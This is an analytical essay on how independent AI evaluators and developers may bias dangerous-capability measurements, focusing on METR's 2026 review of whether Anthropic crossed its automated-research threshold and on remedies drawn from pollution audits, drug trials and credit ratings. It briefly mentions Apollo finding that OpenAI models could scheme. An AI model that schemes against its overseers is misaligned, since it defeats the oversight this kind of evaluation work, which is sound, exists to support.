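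Anthropic recognises part of this problem in its rules for choosing reviewers for its risk reports. The rules exclude any team whose income and standing come entirely from work with Anthropic and its peers, but a team that gets most of its income from that work could apparently still qualify.

There is no clear public case of a developer cutting off an evaluator for reporting danger, and there is some evidence that developers don't do this. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report and then received more access to the company. Apollo kept assessing OpenAI's models after finding that they could scheme. But evaluators who soften a finding to protect their access don't get cut off either, so we can't tell from these cases how often fear of losing access affects what evaluators write.

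#### Incentives to overstate danger

Alarming results bring evaluators attention and money, which creates the opposite temptation. Choosing among analyses can raise a score as much as it can lower one. If a model is exactly at the trigger, the highest of five independent results would average 5.8 points above it.

METR did not behave this way with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its standard method gave the lowest of its three estimates, whereas an evaluator looking for attention could have led with 270 hours. A single case can't settle the matter, though.

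Developers can gain from alarm too. Calling a model almost too dangerous to release also advertises its power, and a pause may win goodwill. Ortutay reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced its delay. One day's trading proves little, particularly as *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, it is hard to argue that investors always punish a company for slowing down.

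Some people therefore distrust such announcements. 刘 quotes online commenters who thought OpenAI's August pause might be marketing, or that other companies might copy it to explain disappointing training runs. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI development in June 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that it did not seem like a genuine call to slow down.

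There is no direct evidence that either company exaggerated a result, and both gave up time they could have used to train models. But letting developers interpret their own tests invites this suspicion, because outsiders who can't see the evidence have little way of telling a real danger from an advertisement or an excuse.

Some of these pressures affect how hard people test and others affect how they describe the result, and their strength varies from case to case, so we can't assume they cancel out. They will probably leave readers knowing less about both safe and dangerous models.

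### Acting before the measurement is certain

The main reply to all of this is that a developer does not have to wait for a precise measurement. The best example is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had not determined whether the model was capable enough to need the ASL-3 protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it applied them. Its policy at the time required them if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet shown that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had expected the result to be close and had begun preparing the protections before they were needed.

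The safeguards included classifiers to block dangerous requests, along with more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy something as large as a model. The company reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. It has instead kept them and worked to improve them.

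The choice of analysis is much less dangerous if the developer must act unless it is 95% confident that the model is below the trigger. With a standard error of 5 points, it would have to act on any result higher than about 8.2 points below the trigger. If the model were exactly at the trigger, the developer would act 95% of the time with one analysis. If it chose the lowest of five, it would still act 77% of the time, compared with 3% under a rule that waits for a result to cross the trigger. The stricter rule also causes more false alarms. With one analysis, a model that is really 5 points below the trigger would set off the safeguards about 74% of the time.

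Under this rule, a developer that dislikes the consequences still faces pressure, now to argue that it can rule out a crossing. That pressure was fairly weak in the ASL-3 case, because the classifiers needed only moderate extra computing power and Anthropic later described the overall cost as reasonable. Anthropic released the model on schedule and did not stop training. A company that had to give up months of training whenever it couldn't rule out a crossing would be under much more pressure to conclude that it could.

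Adopting safeguards as a precaution protects the science best when the safeguards are inexpensive and testing continues afterwards. Once they are in place, staff can look for dangerous abilities without putting a launch at risk, and a high score only confirms a decision the company has already made. This works less well if a low score would let the company remove an expensive safeguard, because the company then has a reason to want low scores again.

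A company might reasonably decide, as a precaution, to put the same protections on every new model whatever the test results. That could be very safe, but the results would no longer affect what the company did, so it would have less reason to pay for good tests. It would also have little evidence to show anyone else. Anthropic found that acting under uncertainty protected its own models but gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same. Being unable to rule out a danger is enough reason for a developer to be careful, but it gives rivals little reason to give up revenue.

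Amodei has written that Anthropic would voluntarily stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This promise doesn't depend on a test result, so nobody has a reason to distort one, but nobody outside the company can tell when the promise requires it to stop. The six-week delay has the same weakness, because Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its own progress by January.

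A fixed waiting period avoids some of these problems, because days are much easier to count than dangerous abilities are to measure. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the industry, according to Nolan. But someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier, and a developer in a hurry could avoid the wait by deciding that its latest model does not.

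## Did Anthropic cross its threshold for AI-accelerated research in 2026?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research provides the best public example of a measurement close to a tripwire. METR reviewed the company's reasoning about this danger twice in 2026 and also made its own measurement. The result was so close to the threshold that people who accept METR's figures can still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it.

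### The February report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees. METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report had shown it.

When Anthropic asked the employees whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, the most sceptical answer they could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero.

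Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Because it singled out people whose answers implied more risk, the follow-up could only shift the result toward less risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that Anthropic had counted one of the five as a "no" even though that person had never directly answered the question.

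Employees could see from the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model needed a higher safety level. METR thought this might have made some of them play down the model's abilities. METR's randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had also left it sceptical that people can judge such effects well.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic had asked whether AI could do a researcher's whole job. AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose the direction of the work.

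METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. The public had also used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. This evidence exists only after a release, so it can't help anyone assess a model that a company uses only internally.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review but let METR publish it without redactions. METR recommended a larger survey with more neutral wording, and measures that might reveal an acceleration earlier, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency.

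### What "a factor of two" compares

Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and again in July. Version 3.4 of its policy took effect on 8 July, a week before the date up to which the next risk report covered the company's models. Under Anthropic's new wording, a crossing would occur if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also occur if there were a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four conditions:

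- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".
- The rate must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and "the fastest rate of extended progress" it saw before AI contributed significantly to research. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
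- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring "even greater acceleration".

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Because each year's gains multiply those of the year before, this far more than doubles the gain made in a year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. A developer progressing at double the rate would achieve two years' worth, an 81-fold gain, in a single year.

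The threshold therefore compares progress now with progress in the past. That is different from asking how much faster research goes with AI than it would go without it. Two invented cases show how far apart the answers can be, taking the past rate of progress as 1:

| Case | Rate now without AI | Rate now with AI | Speed-up from AI | Change from the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New staff and AI both help | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 times | Doubled |
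| Easy ideas run out and AI fills the gap | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 times | None |

Only the first case could cross the threshold. The July revision ruled out the second.

### What a crossing would have required

Crossing the threshold would not by itself have required Anthropic to stop training, because the policy's requirement to delay also depends on what its rivals are doing.

For a model at this level, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security projects, which it had launched by April. It also plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs, and systematically check its models' alignment. It aims to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it rewards for finding them. Most of these plans are goals from its safety roadmap, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

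The firmest new duty is outside review, which applies if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and the public risk report omits information that readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic must then show an outside reviewer a nearly complete version, and the reviewer publishes an opinion that covers, among other things, whether the redactions were reasonable. Below the threshold, such a review is required only if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. The Trust had not requested one for the August report, according to thezvi, but METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway.

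Anthropic therefore had less reason to bias this measurement than a company facing a halt would have. It still had some reason to do so, because announcing that AI was dramatically accelerating its research could have alarmed the public and prompted regulation.

### The August report

Anthropic published its next risk report in mid-August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it added to its products and systems, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

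According to Benzinga, this factor compared research with AI to research without it. That is the comparison in the fourth column of the table above, so even a precise figure would not have shown whether Anthropic had met the policy's main condition.

The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before, and that its best task-based tests were saturated. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

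The private version, which METR read, was less definite about the factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it still considered an overall figure above 2 plausible. The public sentence fairly summarized the central estimate but left out this uncertainty, which mattered more because the estimate was so close to the threshold.

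METR used figures in the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2 and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. But this was one indicator among several, so it doesn't show that the overall figure was 1.97.

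METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what METR called an "early warning threshold". These findings are consistent because a useful tripwire has to trigger before the danger arrives.

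The public had to rely on Anthropic's August wording for about 12 weeks, until METR's review appeared. By then, 16 weeks had passed since 15 July. If the rate of progress had doubled, Anthropic would have made advances in those 16 weeks that would have taken more than seven months at the old rate.

### METR's own measurement

METR published its own assessment of Anthropic's acceleration on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but received free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

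METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so it could not check the internal test scores by running its own tests. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, though Brinsa reports that the access it gave exceeded METR's expectations.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) led with "around twice as quickly", which is METR's central conclusion but gives little idea of this range.

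The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Rate after October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
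| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. If we treat it as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio was 2 or more. But the estimate also depends on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions. METR said that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. It published the whole range, which protects readers against selective reporting.

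METR offered two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, which would make the comparison misleading.

The ratio also depends on the choice of baseline. METR compared the past year with the average rate over the preceding 19 months, while the policy refers to the fastest extended period without significant help from AI. If that fastest period was 20% quicker than METR's baseline, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. If AI was already adding 10% to progress during METR's baseline period, removing that help would raise the ratio to about 2.1. Anthropic also progressed relatively slowly for a period before late 2025, which could make the later increase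 look larger than it was.

The scores of newer, unreleased models are the best evidence that the change was more than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models' scores make that much harder to believe, and including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in a recent Anthropic system card.

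An index of general ability may still be a poor guide to research ability. Model 2, an internal model in the August report, scored only about 1.5 points higher on the index than Anthropic's best earlier model. But on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The index could therefore miss improvements that are very relevant to this threshold. It could also overstate progress in open-ended research, where answers are harder to grade than on a benchmark.

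### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

Faster progress on benchmarks could have many causes. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, it thought, AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Its guess was about 80%, with substantial uncertainty.

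The 80% figure is METR's judgement, and readers can't reproduce it from the index because the index doesn't show why scores rose. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and AI had let them try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor.

METR's central guesses are compatible with both a doubling of progress since the earlier period and Anthropic's statement that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of two. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, as in the first case in the earlier table. AI would then be making research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling,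 and 80% would easily satisfy that.

#### Faster researchers and faster progress

Estimates of how much AI speeds up individual researchers are much higher. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa works at METR but was giving a personal view, and some colleagues disagreed with it.

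Doubling researchers' output doesn't double progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would need to work for progress to double:

1. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better algorithms. If the growth of compute hasn't changed, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. In Anthropic's example, compute would still provide a threefold gain, so algorithms would have to provide the remaining 27-fold gain, or three normal years' worth in one year. Cotra uses a range of two to three times as fast.
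2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the researchers speed up, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of their speed. They must therefore work four to nine times as fast.
3. Researchers use up easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so they need still more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that they now need to be about ten times as fast.

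This is surprisingly close to the 12 times that staff reported. But the calculation uses a very simple model, and METR's earlier warning that people are bad at judging AI's effect on their own work also applies to reports of large effects. The calculation mainly shows that a twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling of the company's progress could both be true.

### The redacted evidence

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

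The redactions are concentrated in the sections on the most disputed questions. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report, notes that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis is directly relevant to the policy's final condition, that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

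Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. As Brinsa recounts, McCandlish conceded that the missing details would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but argued that those details had commercial value and could help competitors speed up.

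That is a serious argument, because if the evidence explains how Anthropic doubled its progress, publishing it could speed up the race the company says it wants to slow. But keeping the evidence secret also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive affected a particular redaction. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and said readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

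The hidden evidence might not settle the matter for everyone. METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and suggested that Congress demand the full version.

#### What readers can still check

Outsiders can compare the published index estimates to see how much they depend on METR's choices. They can also test the models Anthropic has released. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's evidence from public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

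Scores from public models can't replace the missing evidence, however, because unreleased models contributed so much to the estimate of 1.9. Later public scores will help a little, since they should stay well above the old trend if progress at Anthropic really has doubled and it releases models about as strong as its internal ones. But they would still be weak evidence of how much of the improvement AI had caused.

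### Had Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Based on METR's report and the policy, Cotra thinks Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, which Cotra quotes, said only that the company "may imminently meet" it. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about things that may never happen, so this wording doesn't establish that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. But the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, and a company that thinks it may cross "imminently" is close to expecting to.

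The public evidence suggests that Anthropic is about as likely as not to have crossed its threshold by October 2026. METR's central estimate is close to 2, and its guess about AI's share is comfortably high enough. The main reasons for doubt are the baseline, the lower estimate with all developers' models, and the hidden analysis of bottlenecks. The evidence for a crossing by 15 July is weaker, because METR called that only plausible.

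The result is so close that the answer depends on the standard of proof. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold. It would have had great difficulty doing so in October 2026, when METR's interval extended to 2.8, and probably in July as well. Under the current version, 3.4, the threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it has been, so an ambiguous result no longer counts as a crossing, as it would have under the 2024 policy.

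#### What METR's reviews contributed

Without METR, the public would have known much less. When METR reviewed the February report, it found a miscounted survey answer that no outside reader could have spotted, and in November it revealed that Anthropic had been more doubtful in private than in public. It also estimated the acceleration and stated how uncertain the estimate was. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is mild evidence against the suspicion that METR found the result it was looking for.

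But only one evaluator did this work, using records that Anthropic supplied. The disagreement within METR suggests that a second team with the same access might have chosen another baseline or put AI's share at 50%. METR's conclusions were also easy for Anthropic to accept, because McCandlish largely agreed with them, they included a finding of low risk, and they did not require the company to stop training. We don't know whether Anthropic would have been as open with METR if a figure of 2.0 instead of 1.9 had required it to stop.

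## What would make evaluators more independent, and what is the evidence?

Nobody has tested experimentally whether AI evaluators reach different conclusions when developers neither choose nor pay them. Other industries have had this conflict of interest for much longer, and researchers have measured how it distorts results there. In one case, they also tested a remedy.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

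Since 1996 Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly audits of factories that could pollute heavily. Ordinarily, the factory hires and pays an audit firm, which is supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 of these factories.

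The ordinary system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified auditors and could decertify them for inaccurate reports. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. But factories said they could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), while proper measurements at a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors presumably did not take all the readings they reported.

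The researchers moved about half of the factories to a new system with four changes:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these factories themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
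4. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readings that auditors falsely put within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |
| Pollution that auditors reported | | 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher |
| Pollution that factories actually emitted | | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

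The fall in pollution came mostly from the dirtiest factories. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for them, so they had the most to fear from an accurate report. Better audits might have reduced pollution much less if nobody had acted on them.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the factory neither chose nor paid them. This may be the most useful finding for AI, because it suggests evaluation could improve without new evaluators, who would be hard to find.

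The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A well-paid auditor might still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings. Repeat visits would be less effective if factories could still reward lenient auditors by rehiring them, and a randomly assigned auditor might skip the work if the fee didn't cover its cost.

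### Drug trials and credit ratings

In 2017, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published a review of drug and medical device studies by Andreas Lundh and colleagues. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference, and the sponsored studies did somewhat better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment).

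Sponsors can get favourable results honestly by funding only products that are likely to work. They can also get them by comparing their product with a weak rival treatment, which a check of how carefully they ran the trial may not catch. An AI developer that sets the scope of an evaluation can influence the result in a similar way, even if the evaluator does everything properly.

Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A simple difference in method would not easily explain that pattern.

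Another 2011 study, by Griffin and Tang, compared two teams within a single agency. The internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. This is some evidence for separating evaluators from colleagues who sell to the client, which matters for a firm like Accenture. But separation helps only if the evaluators' opinion is the one published.

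Credit ratings are probably the closest parallel to AI evaluation, since a few agencies make difficult judgements about clients they hope to keep. Pollution audits resemble tripwires in that they compare a number with a legal limit, but anyone with the right equipment can repeat a pollution reading within days and expect a similar result. AI results can depend much more on the evaluator's choices, as they did in METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Gujarat pollution audit experiment also had 34 to 42 audit firms, while some AI dangers have only one or two specialist evaluators.

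We can reasonably expect AI evaluators to favor whoever pays and rehires them, because people in three quite different industries did. The effect could be much larger or smaller for AI evaluators, and Duflo and colleagues urge caution in applying their results elsewhere.

### Pooled payment

Developers could pay a levy into a common fund that an independent body would use to hire evaluators. A developer could then not punish a bad report by withholding the next fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists this option alongside pools run by regulators and payment by insurers or business customers. It recommends none of them yet, because there is little evidence about which works, but it calls for progress towards some alternative by the end of 2026. The largest new commitment since that paper, the White House accord, still has each company hire its own auditor.

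Lack of money is unlikely to be the obstacle. The paper very roughly estimates that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, one lasting several months $1 million or more, and continuous oversight several million dollars a year. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $500,000 from a company with $500 million in revenue and $10 million from one with $10 billion.

The difficulty is deciding who controls the fund. If developers ran it together, they could favour lenient evaluators, which might be worse than having each company choose its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published in September 2026, proposes an independent body to handle both funding and accreditation. Developers would not control that body, but evaluators would depend on it for both money and accreditation, and might hesitate to criticise it.

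Insurers have a more natural reason to want accurate results, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This incentive works best for ordinary business losses. An insurer's liability normally stops at the policy limit, so it has little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that costs ten times the limit from one that costs a thousand times the limit. *Frontier AI Auditing* also doubts that insurance suits the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Two of the paper's authors worked for the AI Underwriting Company, so a lack of interest in selling insurance doesn't explain this caution.

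### Government funding or testing

Governments could use taxes to pay outside evaluators, or have their own staff do the testing. Neither group would need fees from developers, and government staff can work with classified information. The cost is modest by government standards, judging by the budget of Britain's institute.

But governments have interests of their own. A government that wants its national companies to win a technological race may not welcome a finding that slows them down, and a new administration can change what an institute studies, as happened in the United States in 2025. Public money also doesn't give evaluators access to a company's systems. The British institute could not run the tests it needed on GPT-5.5's final safeguards, and a larger budget would not have helped.

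*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* proposes assigning the development of evaluations to those who are both capable and suitable. It also suggests using brokers to connect third-party evaluators with AI companies. A public broker could help small evaluators that developers would not think to invite, though developers could still refuse.

### Random assignment

If evaluators are assigned to developers at random, they can't win extra business by being known as lenient. Suppose there are ten qualified evaluators and one of them passes almost everything. A developer that can choose its evaluator will pick that one every time. With random assignment, it gets the lenient evaluator only 10% of the time.

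The draw would cost almost nothing, but evaluators would lose some of the knowledge they gain from working with the same company for years. Developers would also have to reveal their secrets to more organisations.

The shortage of evaluators is a more serious problem. If only one outside group can properly test whether a model can help someone build biological weapons, random assignment offers no choice. Even with more evaluators, some would have to drop out of a particular draw because a rival of the developer had invested in them or because their staff had recently worked there. For now, random assignment looks practical mainly for broader work, such as checking whether a company followed its own safety policy, which accountants and security firms could learn to do.

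### Repeat tests by a second evaluator

In Gujarat, an auditor who invented readings was likely to be caught because each one had many chances of a repeat visit. An audit team could cover 15 factories a year. If a second team checks each factory's report with a probability of 20%, the chance that it checks at least one of the 15 is:

1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 96%

An AI evaluator might complete only two large assessments a year. If 20% of assessments were repeated, as in the Gujarat experiment, the evaluator would have a 36% chance of being checked at least once a year. About 80% of assessments would need to be repeated to match the deterrent in Gujarat.

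A large developer can afford to repeat a million-dollar assessment, but repeating it takes a second team of experts. These experts are scarce, so they would have to leave something else untested.

Disagreement between the teams would not prove that either was biased, since one may have found better prompts. Writing down their methods beforehand and working separately would reduce this problem. Repeat tests are easier to compare for AI than for pollution, because emissions change from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for the second team to test. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests inspecting auditors through repeat audits with equal access, and tracking how often auditors agree when they have the same evidence.

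A repeat test is also more convincing if the developer can't prepare for the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The evaluator could reuse the questions without worrying that someone had trained the model on them.

### Guaranteed publication

An evaluator with a guaranteed right to publish can report a bad result without the developer's approval. A contract or law could set a deadline for publication and limit redactions to a few kinds of information. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions.

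This would do nothing about reports that nobody knows exist. Medical researchers record trials in public registers before the trials start, so others can notice when the results never appear. A register of outside AI evaluations could work the same way. Each entry would need only the evaluator, developer, subject and date, and would cost very little to produce.

A developer that can't stop an evaluator from publishing may show it less. This is a good reason to combine a right to publish with a right of access, since either is easy to undermine without the other. The right to publish can cover the evaluator's conclusion and the fact that material was redacted, but it can't safely cover all the evidence, because some of it would help attackers or competitors.

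### Protection from retaliation

A developer could sue an evaluator, suspend its accounts or refuse to work with it again. Small organisations are especially vulnerable to lawsuits. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of a company suing over an honest report that hurt its share price. An evaluator that fears such a lawsuit might avoid the most dangerous models, where outside testing is most valuable.

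The paper proposes "safe harbours", rules that protect evaluators from lawsuits and account suspensions if they test in good faith, handle sensitive information responsibly and report their findings in an agreed way. Developers could promise much of this in their contracts without waiting for a law. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a Stanford, MIT and Princeton workshop also called for legal protection.

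Too broad a shield would protect careless evaluators as well as honest ones. If the developer also escaped liability by passing an audit, people harmed by its AI system could have nobody to sue. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". *Frontier AI Auditing* partly agrees and opposes giving companies a broad liability shield in return for a shallow audit.

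A safe harbour cannot easily stop a developer from quietly declining to invite an evaluator back, because the developer can always say that it wanted different expertise. Multi-year contracts would help, particularly if the developer had to justify to a third party any decision to end them early.

### Licensing, and the market for leniency

A licence could keep out evaluators who are incompetent or plainly dependent on a developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends tiered certificates for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board after the Enron scandal to decide who may audit public companies, and to inspect those auditors' work and fine them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the EU's AI Office held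 on the qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* takes the German TÜV organisations as its model. They grew out of steam boiler inspection and now certify many kinds of products. The article argues for creating trusted testing bodies before a disaster makes them necessary.

Developers might choose the most lenient licensed evaluator. Strict evaluators would then lose business, and those that remained would learn to be less strict. Some proposals rely even more on competition. A government would set a maximum level of risk, and private bodies would compete to find efficient ways of keeping companies below it. This could produce better and cheaper tests, but only if companies can't get a lower standard by choosing a cheaper evaluator.

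There is strong evidence for this objection. Every auditor in the Gujarat experiment was licensed, but under the ordinary system they still gave false passes in 29% of cases. The TÜV model has had failures too. In 2018, TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary certified a mining company's dam at Brumadinho as stable. The dam collapsed a few months later, killing about 270 people.

Licensing therefore seems useful mainly for creating a list from which someone other than the company being evaluated picks the evaluator. Lawmakers have rarely gone on to take the choice away from the company. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the reform that followed Enron left this out. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

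### The AEF-1 standard and the Forum's letter

The main existing rules for AI evaluators are voluntary, and the evaluators wrote them. The AI Evaluator Forum published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it.

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent, and comes with a checklist. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and payment must not depend on the result. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods. They must also publish a conflict-of-interest policy and, for each evaluation, disclose relevant conflicts and any limits on their access or on what they could publish. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were among the first to adopt it.

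The AEF-1 standard relies more on disclosure than on prohibition, as Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* illustrates. In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations, and took nothing from the companies themselves. METR would have refused these donations, but the standard lets Transluce accept them and still call its evaluations independent, as long as it discloses them to readers. The percentages are more informative than a list of donors' names, but Transluce could still lose a good part of its budget if Anthropic's value fell sharply.

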